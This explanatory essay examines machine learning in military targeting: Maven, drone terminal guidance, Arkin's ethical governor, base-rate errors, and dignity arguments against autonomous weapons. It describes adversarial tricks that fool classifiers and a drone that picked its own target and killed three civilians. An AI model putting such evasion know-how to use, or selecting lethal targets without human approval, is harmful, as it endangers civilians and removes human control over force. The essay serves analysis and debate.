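# The ethics of machine learning in the use of military force: human judgement, automation and private developers

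## How is machine learning used in applying force?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data, so the program's behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Armed forces now use it at nearly every stage of an attack. It searches drone and satellite footage for possible targets, suggests which weapon to send, and steers drones through the last seconds of flight. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of one such system, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Smart weapons* that the country's forces use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets.

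Whether any of this is acceptable depends heavily on what the software computes and on what remains for a person to do.

### How a classifier works

A programmer could write a rule by hand for identifying military vehicles in drone footage, such as marking anything longer than four metres, warmer than the ground and moving along a road. Anyone can inspect this rule and see how it fails, because it would mark a moving bus and miss a tank parked under netting.

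Machine learning starts from training data, in this case a large set of frames in which people have drawn a box around each military vehicle and labelled it. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure runs each frame through the model, compares the output with the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The final numbers encode whatever patterns separated tanks from everything else in those frames, without anyone having written down what a tank looks like.

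Those regularities may be the wrong ones. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French recounts an experiment in which three computer scientists deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it labelled an animal a wolf wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Many of the graduate students who then examined its output trusted it, although all of them had taken a machine-learning course. French also cites MIT students who manipulated colours to make a Google image classifier label a turtle as a rifle. In a war, the other side has good reason to look for similar tricks. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports that Russian crews have begun painting zebra-like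 stripes on their vehicles to confuse Ukrainian drones.

For each object it finds, a classifier of this kind outputs a confidence score, say between 0 and 1. Somebody then picks a threshold, and the software draws a box only round objects that score above it. A civilian lorry that gets a box is a false positive. A tank that gets none is a false negative. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, which some invented numbers make plain. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under a drone and 50 of them are military. With a low threshold the model marks 45 of the 50, along with 38 civilian vehicles, so that nearly half of its 83 boxes are wrong. With a high threshold it marks 30 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. Now only one box in seven is wrong, but 20 military vehicles drive on unseen. No setting removes both errors, and choosing between them is partly a moral choice, since it weighs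 a missed enemy against a civilian in danger. (The score itself also needs care. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the model is right nine times in ten, least of all in weather or terrain that its training data lacked.)

Few real figures are available. The Ukrainian ministry trains models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames, and says that its platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams, at 2.2 seconds per item. It does not give a false-positive rate with these figures, although that rate matters more for civilians than the detection rate.

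### The targeting cycle, and Maven

The targeting cycle is the series of steps in which a military finds a possible target, identifies and approves it, attacks it and assesses the result. The Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, is now used in every step. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its lead contractor is the data company Palantir, which joined after Google withdrew from the project in 2018.

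The first step is to find targets, and the problem was that there were too many images to search. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven combines many feeds (179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024), and computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. To identify the target, an analyst reviews the label and confirms or rejects it, and can consult radar, intercepted signals and documents on the same map.

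The user then selects the target, and an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. The sensor feeds then show the effect of the strike. Maven also includes large language models, which are trained on very broad collections of text and can be adapted to many uses, including military ones. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary English, have them search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and request possible courses of action. According to CSIS, the first model to provide these functions was Claude, made by the company Anthropic.

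CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence for the speed is fairly good. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS offers much less evidence for the rigour, and some of its account rests on unpublished Palantir documents. None of its figures measures how often analysts confirmed a wrong label or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. The people confirming the labels may also be new to the system. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes a planned eight-hour standard course for operators.

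Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that supplies information, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. It both automates and augments human work. Automation gives a machine a task that a soldier or officer used to do, such as counting the vehicles in an image. Augmentation extends what a person can perceive or work out while the person keeps the task, as when a commander sees every friendly unit and every sensor feed on one map. Because Maven does both, it makes more sense to classify each task than the whole system.

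### Guidance inside the weapon

Ukraine's drones carry the learned model on board because both armies jam radio signals along the front. A drone that loses its pilot's signal in the last stretch of its flight usually misses. With terminal guidance, a small onboard computer steers the drone through that stretch.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law demonstrating the technique in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a drone until he found a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then selected it on his monitor. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car, correcting its course all the way. In combat, the onboard system takes over for about the last 500 metres. The underlying model was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, lighter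 vehicles and flying objects. According to a military analyst in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, such software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, but does not understand the situation as an operator would.

Older drone targeting software tracked a patch of pixels and lost it when the target drove into shadow. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent in *AI drones in Ukraine* that his recognition software had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. He called the results preliminary, and he has a commercial interest in the software. There is less doubt that the technique has spread. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that it reached small drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

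### Who is in the loop?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A US policy directive, now under revision, and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define the term in nearly those words. An aircraft that flies without a pilot does not meet this definition if a human selects its targets.

Writers often describe human control over a weapon in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves attacks or steps in to stop them. Which category a weapon falls into depends on orders as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's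 Altius drone. Anduril markets the drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still approved each engagement.

The drone in the field outside Kyiv has a human in the loop because the pilot chose the car, although he can't call the drone off if jamming cuts the link after the lock. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes a contrasting case, a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, citing a New York Times investigation. Operators launched the drone towards a petrol station with no radio link and no designated target, and its software chose what to attack, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise. It missed and exploded against an apartment building, killing three people. On that account, nobody was in or on the loop. However, because the deaths came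 from a miss, the case is weaker evidence about how well software selects targets than the headline suggests.

Ukraine's longer-range "middle strike" drones fall somewhere between. In June 2026 the country's defence ministry explained that operators fly them to a designated grid square, where the onboard system takes over, searching the area, marking a target once it recognises one, and guiding the dive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) adds that against an air-defence position the system identifies the launcher or radar and designates it automatically. Two months later the ministry stated that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. Both statements can be true if "decision" means choosing the grid square and the type of target, but then no person has picked the particular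 launcher, and the drone closely resembles an autonomous weapon.

The US definitions don't settle such cases either. Under them, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets.

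### Where advice becomes decision

Decision support doesn't avoid this problem, even though a person always gives the order. An example that French takes from the writers Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson shows why. A soldier's device alerts him that three adult men are one kilometre ahead and approaching. It gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance, and offers three buttons: investigate further, pass the track to a drone, or coordinate a strike.

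A label such as "59 percent hostile" is formally advice, but a soldier in a hurry may read it as "hostile". Eichler and Thompson would address this by teaching soldiers statistics. French thinks the real problem is that a device that labels men hostile has already done part of the judging, even if it gives a percentage. On this view, a device that reports where the men are and what they are doing leaves the soldier to judge whether they are a threat.

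Three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), proposed a principle for dividing decisions between people and machines. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* splits a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. They argue that machines should lead on the first three because people are bad at probabilities, and that people should keep the fourth, which involves weighing a military gain against lives.

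The soldier's device shows how hard that is to keep to. The 59 percent is a probability, so calculating it is the machine's job. But somebody also chose the score at which a warning appears, and that choice weighs soldiers' deaths against bystanders' deaths. It is a step-four judgement built into step-three software. DeWees and colleagues also let commanders enter their values beforehand, so that systems can act at machine speed. In their example, a commander gives an enemy carrier 1,000 points and a lost fighter jet minus 500, which makes sinking two carriers for two jets as good as sinking one for none. When a machine acts on these scores, it applies a judgement the commander made earlier about cases in general, and nobody judges the particular case.

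### The law and the two ethics of war

Three principles of the law of war govern all these uses. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, so it may be unlawful to attack even a correctly identified radar if it is beside a full school. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, such as checking again, using a smaller warhead or attacking at a different time.

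A model that classifies vehicles is relevant to only a narrow part of applying force. Kateryna Bondar, a drone specialist at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that models trained on footage from Ukraine's mostly cheap cameras could distinguish a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a soldier from a civilian remained an unsolved problem.

These principles belong to the ethics of fighting a war, which philosophers separate from the ethics of going to war. Going to war requires a just cause, such as defence against invasion, and force must be a last resort. On the traditional view the two are independent, so even a defender with a just cause may not bomb a market, and soldiers on the unjust side must also spare civilians. People arguing about military AI often confuse the two. Azhnyuk told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, Ukraine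 will lose, and that a defeated Ukraine could not argue about the ethics of AI. This is a serious reason for a country under invasion to want the technology, but it does not show that any particular strike with it is lawful or right.

These uses raise three groups of disputes. The first is about whether software can apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, whether it may ever select a person to kill, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. The second is about soldiers, who may be safer behind such systems but may also lose the habit of judging for themselves. The third is about the private firms that build Maven, the language models inside it and the guidance modules on the drones. People disagree about whether those firms may set limits on military use, whether they must, and how far a state can safely depend on them.

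## Can machines apply the laws of war?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known argument that machines could fight more lawfully than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians would then die.

Arkin gives several reasons. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. Losing a machine is more acceptable than losing a soldier, so a machine can hold its fire until the situation is clearer. It would feel no fear, and no anger after the death of a friend. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine information from many sources before firing. It might also avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency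 of people under stress to read new information as confirmation of what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their violations, which might deter some of them.

These reasons vary in strength. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is in no danger either, so distance removes the need for self-defence even without autonomy. Machine learning has a problem similar to scenario fulfilment, since a classifier also fits any input to the patterns in its training data. The point about fear and anger is stronger, and Arkin has data to support it.

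### The 2006 survey of American troops

Arkin's main evidence is a survey that the U.S. Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*) and for the first time included questions on battlefield ethics. The answers below come from Arkin's extracts, from the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* and, for torture, from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

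| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

In addition, 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 10% admitted damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, when it was not necessary. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so, which fits Arkin's argument about emotion.

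The follow-up survey a year later, MHAT V, gives some reasons for caution. Nobody had validated the scales behind the ethics questions. The team focused on what soldiers reported doing, because attitudes predict behaviour only weakly. Among junior male soldiers nine months into a tour, an estimated 5.3% had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily in 2006 and 6.1% in 2007, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share who said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement fell from 10.0% to 7.4%.

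Those figures are still bad, but they mostly concern cruelty and contempt, and none of them shows how often soldiers fired at the wrong person. Many civilians die through honest mistakes. *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper by the US Air Force officer John Thorne (2020), retells two such cases from a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. His team killed a man they thought was throwing a grenade, but he was holding a shoe. One of his Marines shot a young girl in a car the unit mistook for a bomb. A machine without anger could make the same mistakes. To avoid them, it would need to see better than the Marines did, and the survey doesn't show whether it would.

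The survey team recommended better ethics training, and it found that good sergeants and corporals mattered most for the troops' mental health. If anger causes abuse, an army can also reduce abuse by treating the anger.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the component that would keep such a robot within the law. They call it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. Programmers write its rules by hand as explicit statements in formal logic, rather than having a model learn them.

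When the robot proposes an attack, the governor first turns the sensor data into a list of statements, such as "this is an enemy convoy", "it is inside the permitted zone" and "it is near a cultural landmark". The robot may treat something as an enemy convoy only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that someone set before the mission. The governor then compares the list with two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and any one that applies blocks the attack. Obligations, such as a requirement to engage enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement, and the robot may fire only if at least one applies.

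If an attack passes, the governor estimates the harm it would do. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position from which an attack would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. A table then limits collateral damage according to the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. It permits none at 1, low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. If the expected harm is over the limit, the governor tries less effective weapons, and it blocks the attack if none of them keeps the harm within the limit.

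The team tried this in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position where the drone could release a 500-pound bomb and spare both buildings, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi. The limits in the table and the weapon data were invented for the demonstration.

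The governor's decision depends on the accuracy of that first list of statements. In both scenarios, the drone had already identified the enemy correctly before the governor began. Had the drone labelled a group of mourners as soldiers in an open field, the governor would have applied its rules correctly, but to the wrong people. Arkin acknowledges this, listing the task of telling combatants from non-combatants among the daunting problems that remain.

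### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of its targets

Suppose that 10,000 men live in a district and 100 of them are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the other men. It therefore flags 90 fighters and 495 men who are not fighters. In a district of the same size with 3,000 fighters, most of the men it flags would be fighters.

| | 100 fighters in 10,000 | 3,000 fighters in 10,000 |
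|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Other men flagged | 495 | 350 |
| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 15% | 89% |
| Share of all men labelled correctly | 95% | 93.5% |

If a system flags 90% of fighters and 5% of other men, the share of flagged men who are fighters is 0.9*F* ÷ (0.9*F* + 0.05*C*), where *F* is the number of fighters and *C* is the number of other men. This share depends on the proportion of fighters in the population, which statisticians call the base rate, and it is low when fighters are rare.

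As the bottom row of the table shows, the classifier is slightly more accurate in the first district, even though five out of six of the men it flags there are not fighters. A program that never flagged anybody would be more accurate still, at 99%. The accuracy a manufacturer advertises therefore means little without the rate of false flags and the base rate of fighters in the place where an army will use the system. The problem is worst in insurgencies, where a few fighters live among many civilians.

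For 89% of its flags in the first district to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 12 of the 9,900 other men, a rate of 0.12%. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would have to run the classifier on about 2,500 civilians typical of the district without a single false flag.

Thorne proposes pairing the software with an analyst, which he considers the most ethical option currently available. This helps a great deal in the invented example. If an analyst with the same error rates reviews all 585 men, he keeps 81 of the fighters and about 25 of the others, so roughly three in four of the remaining men are fighters. But this assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. They may well make the same mistake if both are given the same blurred frame of a farmer with a spade on his shoulder.

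### Unfamiliar places, deception and shared mistakes

The example also assumes constant error rates, though a classifier's error rates often change when it is used somewhere new. Engineers train a model on footage from particular places, seasons and cameras, and they call the gap between that footage and what the model processes later distribution shift. Suppose that a developer measured the 5% rate in one region and the army uses the system in another, where farmers carry long tools and walk to the fields in groups before dawn. If the rate of false flags doubles, the software flags 990 farmers along with the 90 fighters, and only one flagged man in twelve is a fighter. The operator may see no sign of this, because the confidence scores can stay high.

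An enemy will create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Russian crews paint stripes on their vehicles to make classifiers miss them. It would be worse for civilians if an army gave a civilian lorry the features of a military one, to make its opponent waste ammunition or disgrace itself. Decoys fool people too, but an enemy who captures a drone can test patterns against its software until one works, and that pattern will probably work on every drone running the same model. Enemies can also exploit fixed rules. Once fighters learn that a governor never permits an attack near a cemetery, they have a reason to meet in cemeteries.

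Shared software also spreads unintentional errors. When one soldier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the soldier beside him may not, but two copies of a model will both make the mistake if they receive the same image. If 1,000 drones have an error rate of one in a hundred and their errors are independent, about ten drones will err, in different places and for different reasons, and somebody may notice after the first few. If the errors all come from one make of bus, the average over the year could be the same, but there may be none for months and then hundreds on the day those buses carry refugees down a road the drones are watching.

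However, an engineer who finds the fault can correct it in every copy, which nobody can do with soldiers. People also share errors. In 2006, 17% of the troops held the view that all non-combatants are insurgents, and a whole unit can make that mistake together.

### Surrender and direct participation

Better cameras would help with buses. They would do less for two facts about people on which the lawfulness of an attack can depend.

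A machine applying the laws of war would have to judge whether a fighter has given up. The law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unable to fight, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Under the governor's algorithm, the robot should treat a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a non-combatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner. That instruction doesn't include a method for recognising surrender or injury. Raised hands are fairly easy to recognise in good light, but a man who drops his rifle and lies down may be surrendering, hit or taking cover. Some fighters also fake surrender in order to kill, so a soldier can make the mistake of shooting someone who has surrendered or of trusting someone who hasn't.

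The laws of war are harder to apply when the situation changes after a weapon has locked on to its target. A Ukrainian drone, for example, may lock on to a vehicle and lose its pilot's signal. If the crew then climbs out with their hands up, software trained to recognise vehicles and flying objects has no category for surrender.

The other fact is whether a civilian has joined the fighting. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the usual reading, the act must be likely to harm one side militarily, must cause that harm fairly directly, and must be done to support the other side. A civilian who drives shells to a gun crew at the front is taking a direct part. Most lawyers would say that she is not if she drives the same shells from a factory to a distant port, although the lorry may be a lawful target. The two journeys look alike on video,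 and a teenager on a rooftop with a phone could be correcting artillery fire or talking to a friend.

Soldiers can't see intentions either, but they can shout a warning, ask a neighbour or wait, and they understand why a boy might go up to a roof to get a signal. A robot could also wait, probably for longer. Arkin's design includes tactics for gathering more evidence when the robot's confidence is too low to fire, but waiting helps only if the missing fact eventually becomes visible.

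### What the public evidence covers

The performance figures that armed forces and companies released in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the easier problems. The Ukrainian ministry's 70% detection rate is for military equipment, and the published figures for Maven cover speed and staffing. The hit rates that drone makers quote measure how often a drone struck what its pilot had chosen, which reflects steering more than recognition. The most-discussed wartime cases, Gaza and Minab, mainly concern what people did with a machine's recommendations.

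No armed force appears to have published the rate at which a system in service labels civilians as fighters. There is also no public, independent test of how that rate changes with the weather, in a new region, or against an enemy who is trying to fool the software. Militaries may well have these figures and good reasons to keep them secret, since an enemy could exploit a published weakness. But until outsiders can check some of the figures, they can only take the builder's or buyer's word that a particular system meets the standard of distinction.

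The comparison also lacks a human error rate, which the MHAT surveys don't supply. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* points out that some civilian casualties follow a careful decision to accept incidental harm, while others come from misidentification. Arkin's claim is about which of two error rates is lower, so testing it would require measuring both on the same targets and in the same conditions.

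### Can software weigh lives against military advantage?

Even when the target is certainly military, the attack may kill civilians. According to an ICRC report, such deaths are lawful only if the attackers have met the duties of both precaution and proportionality.

Software is well suited to taking precautions, such as the governor's search through weapons and release positions, because a computer can compare thousands of options in the time a planner takes to compare three. Thorne expects better models of blast and collateral damage to let planners foresee harm that they now miss, including second-order effects on civilians. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, he argues that harm nobody could foresee may be excusable in war, but that soldiers have a duty to minimise the harm they can foresee. On that view, better prediction would give soldiers a duty to minimise more kinds of harm.

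The dispute is over proportionality. Many lawyers hold that no calculation can settle whether harm is excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the value of a target depends on the commander's plan and changes as the battle does. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, rather than a fixed number like a speed limit. Machine learning faces a further difficulty because past strikes, unlike pictures of tanks, have no agreed labels. Reasonable commanders disagree about which strikes were excessive, and a model trained on an army's past decisions would learn that army's habits, including bad ones.

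A table like the governor's can become outdated during a battle. In an invented case, the table gives an air-defence radar an importance of 3, and attacking the radar would probably kill four civilians. In the morning the radar is guiding missiles at aircraft that are evacuating wounded soldiers. By the afternoon the evacuation is over, the front has moved, and the radar covers empty fields. Four deaths might be proportionate in the morning and excessive in the afternoon, but the table gives the same answer both times unless someone changes the 3. Software could learn that the front had moved, but it would need to understand the rest of the campaign to know how much the radar still matters.

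The reply is that armies already put numbers on these things. US forces estimate collateral damage in five steps, which begin with checking that the target is valid and go on to the likely effects of different weapons. DeWees and colleagues further argue that any commander who orders an attack has in effect placed a value on the lives it will take, whether or not she writes it down. A commander who accepts three expected deaths for a bridge and refuses thirty has a limit somewhere in between. If commanders state such trade-offs precisely, others can examine them.

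This reply rebuts the claim that the two sides can't be compared at all, since commanders compare them every day. It is a weaker defence of letting software make the comparison. The casualty estimate is one input to the decision, and the officer who receives it still has to decide whether the number is too high for this target today. DeWees and colleagues concede that a rational choice by their method is only as good as the values behind it.

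For some attacks, a commander can avoid this problem by setting the limit on expected civilian harm at zero. The machine then attacks only targets where it predicts no civilian harm, such as a warship far from any shipping lane, so it has no harm to weigh against military advantage. It still has to estimate the harm correctly, but engineers can test its estimates.

### Not yet, or never?

A common objection is that machines are not yet reliable enough to apply the laws of war. Another is that they never could be, however much they improve. People often switch between these objections without distinguishing them.

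The difficulty machines have in recognising vehicles in bad weather is clearly a limit of current technology. Testing could show whether it has been overcome, and anyone who objects only to the error rate should be willing to change their mind when that rate falls. Telling fighters from civilians is hard partly because sensors are poor and training data is thin. But a person's legal status can also depend on what he did an hour ago or means to do next, which may not show in any image. Soldiers face the same limit, so it is a reason for restraint by whoever is deciding, and it doesn't prove that a machine must always do worse.

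"Never" has its best case in proportionality, but the case depends on a reading of the law more than on the limits of computers. If the law requires a commander's own judgement, then software that predicted that judgement perfectly would still not satisfy it, just as a perfect forecast of a jury's verdict is not a verdict. Those who think that the law is concerned only with results will be unmoved by this. (Some philosophers object to any machine deciding to kill, even one that never errs, and no test result could answer them.)

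How reliable a machine has to be also depends on what it is allowed to do. Arkin's governor, designed for robots, can only block an attack or make it less harmful. An army could fit the same device to weapons that people fire, so that a bomb would not release over a hospital on the device's list. If the device wrongly blocked an attack, the army would miss a target and might lose soldiers who needed the strike. If it failed to block an unlawful attack, the crew would be no worse off than crews are today, unless they had stopped checking for themselves.

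## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Many people would think it wrong to let a weapon choose whom to kill even if, as Arkin expects, engineers build one that attacks civilians by mistake less often than soldiers do. Philosophers have offered three main arguments for this view.

The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro makes one of the earliest arguments about letting machines decide to kill. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he separates the question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the question of whether it ought to make them at all.

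Some critics argue that making fewer errors than soldiers isn't enough to justify using a machine. Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by saying that other armies kill three. He is right about negligence, but it is less clear that his point applies to a commander who chose the machine because it errs less. Every commander who sends soldiers into a town also knows that some will make mistakes. Saving civilians therefore remains a strong reason to use the better machine, and an objection in principle has to outweigh it.

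### Dignity

Asaro compares killing in war with passing judgment in court. He would reject a computer program as a judge however well it performed, because a defendant has a right to ask whether the rule really fits his case and to have a person consider the answer. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, took a similar objection to the UN Human Rights Council. He argued that machines have no morality and cannot die, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. His report also called for national moratoria, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, counts both men among those who appeal to dignity, although Asaro relies mostly on due process and human judgement. Put as premises, the argument is roughly this:

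1. It is wrong to kill a person unless someone has considered whether there is good enough reason to take that life.
2. Only someone who understands what it means to kill a person can consider this.
3. A machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets does not understand it, however accurately it sorts them.
4. So whoever lets a machine decide to kill wrongs the person it kills, even if he was a lawful target.

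Asaro argues that if software can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, an army should give it to the soldiers as an adviser. That would save many of the civilians who would be saved by letting the machine decide, but perhaps not all of them. If the machine alone attacked the wrong target once in 100 attacks, and soldiers advised by it did so twice because they sometimes overruled it when it was right, leaving the decision to the soldiers would mean ten more wrong attacks in every 1,000. Asaro accepts this kind of loss, since he wants human review even of a process that is measurably better than people. Someone who thinks that the number of innocent deaths matters most will not accept it.

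The usual reply is that armies already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew that fires at a grid square 20 kilometres away never sees the people there, and the officer who gives the order thinks about an enemy battery, not each gunner. Asaro himself lists mines, some guided missiles and automatic defences as precursors of autonomous weapons.

This reply forces a choice between two readings of the first premise. If someone must consider each individual, then artillery and most bombing are wrong too, and hardly anyone except a pacifist believes that. If it is enough to consider the attack as a whole, artillery is permissible, but so is an autonomous weapon that an officer sends against a column of tanks he has just seen in an empty valley. Asaro demands a considered human decision in every use of force, which is closer to the second reading, but then we need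 to say what counts as one use of force. Ten shells fired at one battery plainly do, but it is much harder to describe a drone that circles for six hours and destroys three lorries in three different places that way. The reply therefore defeats the strict version of the argument, but not a weaker version that limits how much time and ground one human decision can cover.

(Mines are a poor example for either side. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so defenders of autonomous weapons gain little from the comparison. But a mine can't tell a child from a soldier, and the machine imagined here can.)

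A second reply is that understanding doesn't guarantee respect. A soldier who kills out of hatred knows exactly what he is doing, and it is hard to see why his victim has been treated with more dignity than a machine's. Defenders of the argument can answer that a person who understands what he is doing is at least able to relent. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man no longer looked like a fascist to him. The law would have allowed the shot. An engineer could program a machine to spare certain people, but it wouldn't spare them out of sympathy. How much this matters depends partly on how often soldiers show such mercy, and modern soldiers who fire at long range have few chances to show it.

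### Respect between enemies

Sparrow takes his argument from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. On Nagel's view, anything we do to someone intentionally should be directed at him as a person, and he should be able to recognise it as such. Soldiers can meet this standard while trying to kill each other. A soldier who spares a civilian because she is a civilian, and fires at a fighter because he is a fighter, is responding to something about each of them. Sparrow uses this to build a first argument against autonomous weapons:

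1. Anyone who deliberately kills people in war must still relate to them as persons.
2. This requires somebody who decides whether they should live or die.
3. When a weapon selects its own targets, nobody decides this.
4. So killing with such a weapon is disrespectful, however reliably it picks out lawful targets.

Sparrow then raises the best objection to this argument himself. The third premise treats the robot as the killer, but a robot that is not a moral agent is better seen as a tool, and the officer who launches it as the killer. She may not know who will die, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or someone who plants a mine. If they can respect their enemies, it is hard to see why she can't.

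He doesn't think this fully settles the matter. The more a weapon's makers praise its ability to make complex decisions alone, the less convincing it is to call it a mere tool that carries out its user's intentions. A related worry is that nobody may then be responsible for what it does. But he accepts that some autonomous weapons will have no agency at all, and the first argument fails against those.

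His second argument starts from the way people treat the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet soldiers and lawyers almost everywhere regard it as a crime, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. The same could be true of sending a robot to kill:

1. Soldiers owe their enemies respect as human beings, even when they may kill them.
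2. What counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings.
3. People widely understand sending a machine to choose whom to kill as a sign of profound disrespect.
4. So sending one is wrong, even though a person launched it.

The comparison with missiles and artillery is a much weaker objection to this version of the argument. This version requires only that people see one way of killing as contemptuous and another as acceptable, not that anyone know or consider the victim. People may be inconsistent in seeing them differently, but customs are often inconsistent. It also doesn't help to point out that the victim dies from the same missile whether a robot or a pilot fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's tool, it is part of the means she uses to kill, and people can judge the robot as well as the missile.

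Another reply appeals to the preferences of the people at risk. A civilian living through a war might well prefer an accurate machine to a frightened young soldier. Sparrow discusses a similar real case, involving drones with human pilots. The historian Brian Williams claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, since the civilians did nothing to bring about the war and can only choose which danger to face.

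He is right that their preference doesn't make an attack permissible, but it can still matter to how an army carries out a permissible attack. If a village must be attacked, and the people in it would rather the army used the machine, it is hard to see how ignoring their preference respects them. Their preference also counts against the third premise, because people who prefer the machine presumably don't see it as the greater insult.

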